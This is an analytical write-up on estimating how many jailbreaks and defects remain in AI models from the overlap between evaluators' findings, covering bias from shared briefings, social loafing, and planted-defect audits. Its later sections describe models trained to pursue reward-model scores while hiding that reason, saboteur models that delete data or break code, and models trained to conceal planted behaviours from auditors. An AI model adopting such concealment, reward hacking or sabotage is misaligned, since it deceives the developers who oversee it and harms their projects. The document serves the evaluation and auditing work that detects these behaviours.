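Software engineers adapted this method by replacing the fish with defects and the fishing trips with testers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the two-tester version to a 1973 proposal by Basin, which treated the first tester's defects as the marked fish. In 1992, the method was first applied to software inspection, where several people read the same document looking for mistakes.

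Suppose evaluator A finds 20 defects in a model and evaluator B finds 15, and 10 of these are the same. B found 10 of A's 20, so B seems to find about half of all the defects. If B's 15 defects are half of the total, the total is 30, which matches the formula (20 × 15 / 10). A and B found 25 different defects, so about 5 remain undetected.

The formula tends to overestimate when the numbers are small. Chapman's correction adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

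total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 21 × 16 / 11 − 1 = 29.5

This hardly changes the answer here. The margin of error is a bigger problem. Even if every assumption behind the method holds, a rough 95% range for the total goes up to 36 defects, so anywhere from none to 11 could remain.

The method also needs some findings. When two evaluators both find nothing, the original formula gives 0/0 and Chapman's gives an estimate of zero total defects. Neither result would justify concluding that Fable 5.1 has no universal jailbreaks.

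### Defects that only one evaluator found

With more than two evaluators, the most useful number is how many defects had exactly one finder. Take five evaluators who know of 30 defects between them, 12 of which only one evaluator found. If the developer had hired four of the five, it would have missed the defects that only the fifth found, which is 12/5 = 2.4 on average. This is a direct measure of what an average evaluator added, and it doesn't require any guess about the total. A sixth evaluator of the same kind should find slightly fewer than 2.4 new ones. (The average can hide a lot, of course. If one evaluator found 9 of the 12 alone, losing that one would have hurt much more.)

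The first-order jackknife uses the same 2.4 to estimate the total. It assumes that the number of undiscovered defects shrinks in proportion to one over the number of evaluators, so that five evaluators leave four fifths of what four would leave. The fifth evaluator's 2.4 defects are then the other fifth. Four evaluators would have left 12 and five leave 9.6, which puts the total at 39.6, or about 40. As a formula, with k evaluators:

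total = defects known + (k − 1)/k × defects found once

Chao's lower bound also uses the number of defects that exactly two evaluators found:

total ≥ defects known + (k − 1)/k × (found once)² / (2 × found twice)

If 8 of the 30 defects were each found by two evaluators, the bound is 30 + 0.8 × 144/16, or about 37. If only 4 were, the bound is about 44, which would suggest that the jackknife estimate of 40 is too low.

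*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains where the lower bound on undetected defects comes from. Each defect has its own probability of being found, which can take any value. These probabilities determine how many defects we should expect to be found by no evaluators, by exactly one and by exactly two. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, a standard result, gives a minimum for the first number that depends only on the other two. The bound is exact if all defects are equally hard to find, and otherwise the true total is higher. It ignores defects that many evaluators found because these provide very little information about the ones everybody missed. The observed counts vary by chance, so the calculated bound can exceed the true number.

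### What has to be true

The two-evaluator formula rests on four assumptions:

- The set of defects stays fixed. Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury (2020), in *Vulnerability Forecasting*, describe a scheme in which one team finds vulnerabilities and leaves them unfixed, to see whether a second team finds them again. They note that the estimate applies only to code that isn't changing. For an AI release, every evaluator would need the same snapshot, and the developer would have to hold back its fixes until they had all finished.
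- Somebody can tell when two reports describe the same defect. If A and B had the same lists as before but nobody noticed two of the ten matches, the overlap would fall to 8 and the estimated total would rise to 37.5. The estimated remainder would double, from 5 to about 10.
- Every defect is equally easy to find. Evaluators may differ in skill, but the defects may not differ in difficulty.
- The evaluators' searches are independent. Evaluators who share notes will have too much overlap, which makes the estimate too low. Evaluators who specialise in different kinds of defect will have too little, which makes it too high.

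Specialisation is a serious problem for these estimates in AI releases, because developers often hire evaluators for their different expertise. If a biosecurity firm finds 20 defects in a model's answers about viruses and a security firm finds 15 in its answers about hacking, the overlap is zero. The original formula then divides by zero, and Chapman's gives an estimate of 335 defects in total. An estimate makes sense only within a subject that all the evaluators searched.

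The formula overestimates the number of remaining defects when evaluators have opposite strengths. In the previous section, two such evaluators each found 50 of the 100 defects, and together they found 91. They had only 9 in common, so the formula puts the total at 50 × 50 / 9, or about 278. That implies the pair that did the best job of testing missed 187 defects, when they actually missed 9.

### When some defects are harder

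More often, the formula underestimates the total. In the original version of that example (50 easy defects with p = 0.9 and 50 hard ones with p = 0.1), two evaluators find 50 each, 41 of them the same, so together they find 59. The formula estimates a total of 50 × 50 / 41 = 61, when the true total is 100. That estimate is 39% too low, but the developer wants to know how many defects remain, and the estimate of that number (2 instead of 41) is 95% too low.

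The formula fails because nearly all of the overlap consists of easy defects. Here is what the other two methods give for the same 100 defects, using the average counts:

| Evaluators | Defects known | Jackknife estimate | Chao's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59 | 68 | 61 |
| 4 | 67 | 78 | 84 |
| 5 | 70 | 84 | 97 |
| 10 | 83 | 100 | 100 |

With five evaluators, almost all the evaluators have found the easy defects, so the defects that only one or two of them found are nearly all hard, and Chao's bound comes close to the true number. Going from four evaluators to five uncovers only about three more defects, but it gives the developer a much better estimate of how many remain.

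Estimating the remaining defects from overlap works only if the hard defects aren't too hard to find. If each evaluator found each hard defect with probability 0.01 instead of 0.1, five evaluators would together find 52 of the 100 defects. The jackknife would estimate a total of 54, and Chao's bound would be 58.

Another approach is to sort the defects by difficulty and estimate each group separately. With two evaluators, the easy group gives 45 × 45 / 40.5 = 50 and the hard group gives 5 × 5 / 0.5 = 50, both correct. But the hard group's estimate depends on an average overlap of half a defect, so any single real test would give a very different estimate. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections* (Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam) tried a version of this because the plain method underestimated the remaining faults. Briand and colleagues report that, in this experiment,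 grouping defects by the percentage of inspectors who found them improved the estimates but still left them too low. Putting all the defects that only one inspector found in their own group made the estimates too high.

### Tests where somebody knew the answer

Briand and colleagues tested the methods on documents whose defects they already knew. Software professionals at NASA had read eight versions of four requirements documents, each containing 15 to 29 defects, with six to eight people per version. Briand and colleagues formed every possible team of two to six readers and compared six estimators on each team.

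With two inspectors, three of the estimators, including the jackknife, had median errors of 36% to 52% below the true total. With three inspectors, their median errors were 28% to 34% below it. These errors look similar to the one in the 100-defect example. The Chao estimators had smaller typical errors but were occasionally far off, and the worst estimate from any three-person team was 15 times the true number.

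Briand and colleagues recommend against relying on any of these methods with fewer than four inspectors. With four or more experienced inspectors, they recommend the jackknife. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004) found in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* that most evaluations also recommended the jackknife, although experience of using the method in practice was still needed.

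Briand and colleagues tried scaling estimates up by their usual error, which would mean doubling the two-inspector jackknife estimate if it typically came to half the true total. This didn't work, because scaling up also multiplies the random error. It raised the variance of the two-inspector jackknife to 3.7 times its previous level. Estimates that had been very low were still too low afterwards, and those that had been roughly correct were now too high.

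They also mention a much easier method, which is to ask the inspectors what share of the defects they think they found. In an earlier study, these guesses had a median error of zero. Guesses alone are not a sound basis for a launch decision, but asking evaluators for one before they see each other's results takes almost no effort, and the guess can be checked later against the defects that escaped.

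### How often people rediscover browser bugs

Bug bounties provide much more data than inspections. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied about ten years of security reports for the Firefox browser and fourteen for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. They traced each duplicate to the original report and removed repeat reports by the same person.

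| | Chromium | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 21,453 | 4,804 |
| Duplicate reports | 3,905 | 1,262 |
| Rediscovered at least once, stable releases | 8.63% | 9.27% |
| Rediscovered at least once, development releases | 4.26% | 12.37% |

Ordinary people use stable releases, while development releases go mostly to testers and bug hunters. Earlier studies of smaller samples had found similar rates, such as 7.69% for vulnerabilities in Microsoft's security bulletins.

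For every 1,000 known vulnerabilities in stable Chromium releases, about 914 had only one finder and at most 86 had exactly two. This would normally imply that many more remain undiscovered. Chao's formula would give an estimate of at least 4,800 undiscovered vulnerabilities for every 1,000 known.

That figure isn't credible as it stands, because the set of bugs changed as developers patched them. Nobody can rediscover a patched bug, so fast patching makes the overlap look small. Developers fixed about a fifth of the bugs within five days of the first report. On average, they took 81 days for stable Chromium releases and 12 for development releases, which may be why rediscovery was rarer in development releases. Fewer outsiders were also looking at those releases (198 people reported bugs in them, compared with 1,297 for stable ones).

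Rediscoveries were most common in the first few days after the original report and then declined slowly. Atefi and colleagues conclude that people find a limited pool of vulnerabilities quickly, and that others may stay hidden for a long time. This pattern resembles the example with easy and hard defects, and is another reason not to trust a formula that assumes all defects are equally hard to find.

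### Is there a total to estimate?

Spring (2023) argues in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* that the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities is unlimited in practice, which would mean there is no total to estimate.

The argument starts from Alan Turing's proof that no general method can tell in advance whether any given program will eventually stop (the halting problem). A general method for deciding which states of a program are insecure would have to determine which states the program can reach, and would therefore also reveal whether the program stops. So there can't be such a method.

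Real computers have finite memory, unlike Turing's imaginary ones, but Spring thinks this makes little difference. A program that uses 3.5 gigabytes of memory has about 10^8,428,839,878 possible states, and cryptographers consider a search through even 10^77 possibilities hopeless. A program with a network connection can also receive an endless stream of input.

This doesn't quite establish the conclusion, because a program can have a finite number of vulnerabilities even if nobody can list them, just as a lake can contain a finite number of fish even if nobody can drain it. Spring's own definition counts states as one vulnerability if they break the security policy in equivalent ways, so an enormous number of states need not mean an enormous number of vulnerabilities. But the argument is a good reason to doubt anyone who says that a complex program has none left. Spring writes about ordinary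 software, and checking every possible input to a language model seems at least as hard.

If Spring is right, "about 5 remain" means at most that evaluators like A and B could find about 5 more defects by searching in the same way. Even after those were found, there would always be others, each so hard to find that it has practically no effect on the overlap, like the defects that evaluators found with probability 0.01. An estimate of the findable defects can still help the developer decide whether to keep paying the same kind of evaluator, but it is much less useful for predicting what an attacker with better tools or more patience would find.

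The argument also leads Spring to recommend that developers spend more on quick patches and systems that can withstand an attack, while continuing to use good engineering to reduce the number of vulnerabilities. Spring leaves open whether defenders can make the next vulnerability so expensive to find that attackers stop looking.

### Can anyone count jailbreaks?

Before estimating how many jailbreaks remain, someone has to decide what counts as one jailbreak. An attacker can reword a prompt in endlessly many ways. Suppose two evaluators test the same model, and an analyst counts their successful attacks in three ways:

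| What counts as one jailbreak | A | B | Both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | 200 | 150 | 0 | No estimate |
| Technique | 20 | 15 | 10 | 30 |
| Broad family of techniques | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The evaluators did the same work in each row, but depending on the unit, we get no estimate, an estimate that about 5 techniques are still undiscovered, or an estimate that A and B have found everything.

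Automated red-teaming still requires someone to decide when two attacks count as different. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores novelty by how far an attack is from known examples and public benchmark patterns. Distance is a matter of degree, so anyone counting distinct attacks has to choose a minimum distance between them, and a smaller minimum can produce a larger count.

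As with other defects, it is most useful to count jailbreaks as one if a single fix would stop them all. Two analysts could then mostly agree on the set of distinct jailbreaks, although it would depend on the fix. Spring describes the same difficulty in fuzzing, which means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs to see what breaks, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same vulnerability. Spring adds that the results of separate runs aren't statistically independent, and therefore rejects capture-recapture for fuzzing altogether.

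Some researchers count harmful requests instead of jailbreaks. The requests are easy to count because the tester wrote the list. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tries one attack strategy after another on each request and records which strategy first succeeds. This gives a curve of how many requests the attacks have succeeded on as the budget grows. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the attacks would probably succeed on more requests with a larger budget, but the curve alone doesn't show how many.

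*SCARCE* (2026) treats a jailbreak as a rare event and estimates its probability across a population of users, an adjustable share of whom are attackers. A probability is arguably closer to what a developer needs than a count of defects, because it reflects how often the problem would occur. But the estimate depends on the attacks that the researchers can sample. They expanded about 200 harmful behaviours from a public benchmark to about 2,000 by adding variants, which they still considered too few to represent the variety of real use.

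### Estimates for AI releases

Two searches of research preprints found none that used the overlap between evaluators to estimate how many defects remained in an AI release. A company report or another source may contain such an estimate.

A bug bounty could supply the data for such an estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a programme in which people tried to get past a safeguard against jailbreaks. They submitted 113 reports through HackerOne, and the researchers estimated the total hours of red-teaming from the participants' queries and a survey. Calculating Chao's lower bound would require merging the reports that describe the same jailbreak and counting how many people found each one. It would help if participants had tested the same version throughout and had not seen each other's results.

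Hired evaluators would be easier to organise, because the developer controls which snapshot they get and what subject they work on. The jackknife and Chao's bound don't need any description of the defects, so the developer could report in a system card that 12 defects were found by one evaluator and 8 by two without helping an attacker.

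## When shared information spoils the comparison

Overlap estimates work only if each evaluator searched separately. But evaluators of AI models learn a lot from the developer, published work and one another, which can change how much their findings overlap without changing the number of defects. An evaluator here is an organisation, except in the psychology experiments, which tested individuals.

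### How evaluators come to know the same things

Information can spread between evaluators in at least seven ways:

- The developer's briefing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government red-teamers the design of its safeguards, the vulnerabilities it had already documented and a list of specific prohibited requests. A developer may also share its threat model, meaning its account of who might misuse the model and how, and everyone will then start with the same scenarios.
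- Common tools and test sets. For GPT-5.6, four private organisations all used the same custom access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).
- Published attacks. Two evaluators who have never met can read the same paper and find the same defects with it.
- AI assistants built on the model under test. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI used ChatGPT Agent to help find vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent. Two evaluators who ask one assistant for ideas will probably get similar ideas.
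- Staff who change employers and take their habits and unpublished techniques with them.
- Direct exchange of findings. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* mentions a successful collaboration with CAISI, but not what the two institutes told each other.
- Fixes between one evaluator's turn and the next. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and UK AISI attacked again. Anyone who started in August was testing a different system from the one UK AISI had tested in May.

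Most kinds of shared information raise the overlap between evaluators' findings, while fixes lower it. A briefing can do either. The Frontier Model Forum suggests giving adversarial testers a list of known vulnerabilities so that they don't waste time finding them again. This is sensible, but an evaluator who skips everything on the list will have no findings in common with whoever compiled it. The Forum also writes that confidence should rise when several parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. It should rise less if they all read the same briefing first.

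### What happens to the estimate

Take the two evaluators from the previous section again. A finds 20 defects and B finds 15, but this time the overlap depends on what they knew:

| What happened | Found by both | Different defects found | Estimated total | Estimated to remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B searched separately | 10 | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| A gave B tips | 13 | 22 | 23 | 1 |
| A and B had different areas | 2 | 33 | 150 | 117 |
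| The developer fixed A's findings before B began | 0 | 35 | None | None |

Because of the tips, B spends time reproducing A's findings and finds fewer new defects. The tips also make the estimate of undetected defects too low. If the model has 30 defects, 8 now remain undetected instead of 5, but the estimate has fallen to 1.

Tips show up in dated records because B's reports of defects A had already found will cluster soon after the two were in contact, often with similar examples. If B marks which findings came from tips, an analyst can leave them out. Suppose 9 of B's 15 findings came from tips, and A had also found 4 of the other 6. The estimate is then 20 × 6 / 4 = 30, which is right, although it now depends on an overlap of only four defects.

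Epidemiologists face the same difficulty when they use overlapping lists to estimate how many people have a drug problem, because one service often refers people to another. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls people referred this way "precaptured" rather than recaptured. It shows that standard models, including ones meant to allow for dependence between lists, can give seriously biased estimates when referrals are common.

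If A and B had different areas, their contracts should show it, and sorting the defects by subject will too. In that case, the estimate of 117 is almost useless for judging the model, but an analyst can still make an estimate for any subject that both searched. If A found 4 defects there and B found 3, including the 2 that both found, the estimated total for that subject is 6, so about one remains undetected.

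If the developer fixed A's findings before B tested, the version numbers in the effort record will differ. Retrying A's 20 defects on B's version can confirm this explanation. Fixes can also remove defects that A never found. For example, Anthropic says that after government testers reported one universal jailbreak, it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of vulnerability.

Another method, which biologists use when they remove the animals they catch, applies to this case. Suppose A and B are equally skilled and work equally long. B's 15 defects are three quarters of A's 20, which suggests that three quarters of all the defects were left when B started. A's 20 would then be a quarter of the total, so the total would be 80, with 45 still undetected. I wouldn't base a launch decision on an estimate this unstable, because if B had found 18 defects instead of 15, the same reasoning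 would give a total of 200.

Dependence between two searches can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, as *Mapping and population size estimates of people who inject drugs in Afghanistan* also explains, and an analyst can't tell which has happened from two lists alone. A review of French health databases, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, notes that checking for dependence between any number of sources requires at least one more source. With only two evaluators, an analyst has to rely on records of what each one knew and when.

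### Sharing can still reduce escaped defects

Sharing information with evaluators can still be worthwhile. Anthropic says that its documentation helped government testers concentrate on the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly", and that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries. OpenAI gave UK AISI prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its monitoring models, and received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. It says this access made the testing more efficient and revealed some failures that an ordinary attacker would have found much harder to reach. Neither company reports what a team without this help would have found in the same period, but it is plausible that the access helped, since evaluators who already know how a safeguard works don't have to spend time working it out.

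A briefing can therefore make a release safer and the evaluators less independent at once. Suppose a model has 100 defects, and that a shared briefing raises each evaluator's finds from 40 to 60 but also raises their miss correlation from 0 to 0.3:

| | No briefing | Same briefing for both |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each evaluator | 40 | 60 |
| Found by both | 16 | 43 |
| Added by the second evaluator | 24 | 17 |
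| Missed by both | 36 | 23 |
| Estimated to remain, from the overlap | 36 | 7 |

The briefing cuts the number of missed defects by about a third. The pair would miss more defects with it than without it only if it raised the correlation between their misses above 0.83. But the briefing also makes the second evaluator look less useful, and the estimate of remaining defects based on the overlap in their findings is 7 when the true number is 23. A developer that trusted this estimate might stop testing too early.

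Deep access can also distort the count of escaped defects. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI understand how the system was built, and CAISI later found two new vulnerabilities in the released product. At first it thought they were useless to attackers, but it then developed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If these vulnerabilities were present at launch, they count as escaped defects. A release can thus have a worse record because a well-informed evaluator kept testing it after launch than it would if nobody had examined it closely.

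### The joint test of OpenAI's o1

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, from December 2024, is an early example of separate tests with some coordination. The two institutes ran what they called "separate but complementary" tests, but they agreed on three subjects (hacking, biology, and software and AI development) and compared o1 with the same four earlier models.

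The two institutes ranked o1 differently against earlier models. On the American institute's 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45%, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At the level it called "cybersecurity apprentice", o1 solved 36%, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. The gaps may be within the margin of error, but having both results was useful because they showed that o1's ranking depended on the choice of challenges.

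Both institutes also had only a short period of access to a version of o1 that had trouble using tools and formatting its output, so both had to adapt their software. If those problems masked an ability, both institutes could have missed it. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings, so readers couldn't compare them with the published American ones.

The published summary consists mostly of scores. It doesn't list defects or describe what the institutes told each other during testing, so nobody could use it to calculate the overlap between their findings. The joint test is good evidence that two evaluators can coordinate what they test and still use different methods, but it can't show how many defects would have gone undetected without the second institute.

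### When people know that somebody else is checking

Evaluators can also affect each other without sharing findings. An evaluator who knows that four other organisations are testing the same model may try less hard. Psychologists call this social loafing, and researchers in Berlin have looked for it in several kinds of inspection work.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey had 36 people run a simulated chemical plant for 48 minutes. Besides doing two other tasks, each person had to check an automated system's decisions in 144 cases. Some worked alone, while others believed that a partner was making the same checks and that only the pair's combined result would count.

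People working alone fully checked 112 cases on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Each pair covered 125 between them, which was not significantly more than one person covered alone. If two people had each checked 112 cases independently, they would have covered about 137. Reduced effort seems to explain the shortfall better than partners checking the same cases, since two people who each check 85 at random would cover only about 120.

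In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), Cymek tested whether people who share monitoring find more failures when they expect feedback on their own performance. Without that expectation, they found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair together did no better than one person. When they expected feedback, they did about as well as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals.

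However, people don't always loaf when they work in pairs. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched 320 simulated mammograms for rare targets. In the first experiment, with 60 people, inspectors in pairs couldn't see their partner's marks. They searched as long as people working alone, and pairs found 6.4 of every 9 targets, compared with 3.6 for one person.

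In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from the first. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, while first inspectors spent 8.9. This is weaker evidence of loafing than it looks, because people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which wasn't significantly different from either group. The first inspectors may have worked harder because they knew someone would see their results.

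Cymek suggests that loafing was weaker here because people had only one task, while the chemical plant workers had three. If so, loafing is a bigger risk for an evaluator with several contracts at once.

Measuring evaluators' effort may not be enough to detect a drop in attention. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 people to look for faults on images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, and the other received boards that a robot had supposedly inspected already. The robot marked every fault correctly for three quarters of the session, then missed five. On average, people working after the robot found 3.3 of those five and people working alone found 4.2, although both groups spent about as long and looked at about as much of each board. An evaluator who takes over after an automated red-teaming tool could similarly log the full hours and queries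 while paying less attention.

If loafing grows with the size of the group, adding evaluators could eventually make testing worse. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey describe a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied security at nuclear sites. If each new person makes everyone about 15% less reliable, two or three people do better than one, but a larger crew can do worse. The turning point depends on how reliable each person is when working alone. Suppose an evaluator working alone finds half of the defects, and each additional evaluator makes everyone 15% less likely to find each one. Five evaluators would then find 78% of the defects, compared with 97% if there were no loafing. A sixth would add nothing, and a seventh would reduce the share of defects found.

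I doubt the effect is this strong in red-teaming. The experiments mostly used students doing repetitive work for about an hour, whereas a red-teamer who finds a universal jailbreak can expect some credit, and may work harder because rivals are looking too. Loafing seems more likely when several evaluators rerun the same standard tests and the developer publishes only a combined result.

### A sealed phase, then a joint one

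Developers can get most of the benefits of sharing and still measure independence if the evaluators work separately first and share afterwards:

1. The developer freezes one version of the model and its safeguards, and gives every evaluator the same subject and the same written briefing. Each evaluator records what it already knows, including earlier work on similar models, the tools and AI assistants it will use, and recent hires from the other evaluators.
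2. In the sealed phase, the evaluators have no contact with one another. As soon as they can reproduce a defect, they send it to a third party, who stamps it with the time and the model version.
3. All the lists close at the same moment. The third party merges the duplicates, then works out the overlap and how many defects each evaluator alone found.
4. The evaluators pool their findings and search together, with deeper access if the developer can offer it.
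5. The developer publishes the yields of the sealed and joint phases separately, with the hours spent on each and each evaluator's own sealed yield.

The developer can receive reports immediately and work on fixes before the lists close, as long as the evaluators keep testing the frozen version and nobody passes on hints. Publishing each evaluator's yield should also discourage loafing, if Cymek's result about feedback carries over to organisations.

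The joint phase can test the estimate from the sealed phase. Suppose A and B find 25 different defects between them while working separately, and the overlap in their findings suggests that 5 remain. If they then work together on the same frozen version and find 9 more, the model had at least 34 defects and the estimate was too low. Finding only 2 more would be weak support for the estimate, because A and B might both be missing the same defects. Reporting only "34 defects found by two evaluators" would hide the result of this test and attribute discoveries to the number of evaluators when they came partly from cooperation and extra hours.

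Evaluators can't learn from each other while their findings are sealed. This did no noticeable harm in Cymek's mammogram task, where pairs found 70% of the targets in the last part of the session without seeing each other's marks and 67% when the second inspector could see the first's. But those inspectors had little to teach each other, while a red-teamer's technique may help a colleague find several more defects. If there is time for only one phase before launch, a developer that mainly wants a safer release should probably let the evaluators work jointly, even though it won't learn much about whether to hire both again.

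## Tests with planted defects

When evaluators work separately, researchers can see which defects each one found, but not which defects they all missed. Researchers can solve this problem by planting defects in a model. If they plant ten and two evaluators find seven in total, the evaluators missed three. Researchers can identify those three without waiting for users to run into them or estimating the number missed from the overlap between the evaluators' findings.

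Here, an evaluator is a team, a person or a single run of an AI agent that submits one answer. Runs of one agent wouldn't count as separate evaluators of a real release, but researchers can repeat the runs hundreds of times. Researchers can't repeat a test with the same person, who knows the answer after the first attempt.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game in which some researchers trained a hidden objective into Claude 3.5 Haiku and four teams tried to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, which are AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training in place of human raters.

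The researchers made up 52 mistakes that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude that reward models make these mistakes, using documents that another model had written, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude then exploited the other five too. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except Claude's belief that they earn high scores, so the researchers concluded that Claude had learned to pursue high scores in general. Claude admitted this freely at first, so they also trained it never to give the real reason for its behaviour. If we count defects by cause, the game contained one defect, which produced all 52 behaviours.

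The teams didn't know how the others had trained the model. After an open-ended investigation, each team learned one of the 52 habits and had to explain its cause and list the model's other habits with the same cause. They catalogued odd answers, asked the model to rate its own character (it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy), and tricked it into revealing that it was avoiding the subject of reward models. Some also used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity down into recognisable concepts.

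Three of the four teams got the right answer, all by searching a sample of the training data and finding the few documents that described the 52 mistakes. The fourth team had no training data and failed. On the best team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes using sparse autoencoders. Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data with the same phrase worked equally well, which suggests that access to the data mattered more than the advanced tool.

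### Would any two teams have been enough?

Any two of the four teams would have included at least one that succeeded, but this does not show that a developer needs only two evaluators.

But the game tested only one model with one defect. If the defect had been different, all four teams might have missed it. The game also couldn't show whether the teams tend to miss the same defects, because that would require several defects, some found and some missed.

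The teams also had different access. Only the fourth team had no training data, so the game can't separate the effect of access from the effect of the number of teams. If the fourth team failed because it lacked the data, a second team without the data might well have failed too, while one team with the data might have been enough. In that case, the developer should give its existing evaluator the data before hiring another. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from how the teams compared.

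Even for teams that have the data, the three successes are weak evidence of a high success rate. If each team had only a 37% chance of success, all three would succeed about 5% of the time. Two independent teams with that chance would both fail about 40% of the time.

AI agents have since played the same game many times. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

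This is a large improvement, but it could have been larger. If each agent has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four separate agents would succeed 43% of the time, and at least one of ten would succeed 75% of the time. If "many" means more than four or so, the other agent probably lost some right answers when it combined the findings. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so it may do worse on an unfamiliar model.

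### A human reading an automated auditor's transcripts

Findings got lost in a similar way in a test from January 2026. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal work. The saboteurs sometimes deleted data or broke code when they worked on Anthropic's projects, but they had no training in evading audits. The test also included two benign models.

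An automated auditor called Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models, along with a summary report and average scores for each model. The report and averages exposed only the most destructive of the three saboteurs. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then looked through the transcripts with the most worrying scores and classified all five models correctly within the two hours allowed. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

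Petri had observed the other two saboteurs committing sabotage, and its notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded it. But all five models behaved erratically in many other conversations, so a few clear cases of sabotage barely affected the averages, and Petri's summaries left them out. Treutlein and colleagues say that Petri alone would have succeeded if they had compared the saboteurs with the ordinary Sonnet 4.5, which behaves better than either benign model.

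Bowman and Petri had almost no informational independence, yet Bowman raised the number of saboteurs identified from one to three. A second evaluator who works from the first one's material can therefore be very useful when the first has good evidence but reports it badly. Two hours of reading is also less work than a new search.

Such a reader can correct mistakes in reporting but not gaps in the search. If there had been a fourth saboteur that Petri's conversations never triggered, Bowman would probably have missed it too. Estimating the total from the overlap in their findings wouldn't have revealed the omission. Petri reported one saboteur and Bowman reported three, including Petri's, so the estimate is 1 × 3 / 1 = 3 whether or not a fourth exists. The test also had no evaluator who started from scratch, so it can't show whether Bowman's two hours were better spent reading than searching.

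### AuditBench

Three saboteurs are too few to measure a detection rate. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from demonstrations of it. They then trained all the models not to confess, either by showing them examples of concealment or by using a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

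An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model by chatting with it, usually with one extra tool, and then submitted up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
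| One of three other ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with a second AI writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Petri's transcripts and summaries | 30.9% |
| A version of the model steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The second AI helped because the agent hardly used its tools when working alone. It never tried one of the three prompting methods in two thirds of the runs where that method was available. The steered model often falsely reported having problems, which led the agent to investigate them.

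The type of training mattered just as much. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, compared with 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training. On the second group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Petri's material made the agent slightly worse, although it had helped Bowman a great deal. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri's material, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which suited the January test but not the test of a model that flatters people. This is another reason to let evaluators search separately before they share notes.

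### How detection grows with more runs

Sheshadri and colleagues scored each run separately, so their success rates, such as the 35.5% average with ordinary chat, don't show what share of the behaviours a group of runs would find. If every model were equally hard, four runs would find 83% of the behaviours between them. If the agent always found some behaviours and never found the rest, four runs would find the same 35.5% as one.

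For a few behaviours, the published counts allow a better calculation. One model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, was biased against AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, in 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and in 15 of 16 with the best prompting tools. If these are the true rates, the chance that at least one run succeeds is:

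| Runs | Ordinary chat | Sparse autoencoders | Best prompting tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 50% | 94% |
| 2 | 12% | 75% | Over 99% |
| 4 | 23% | 94% | Over 99% |
| 16 | 64% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

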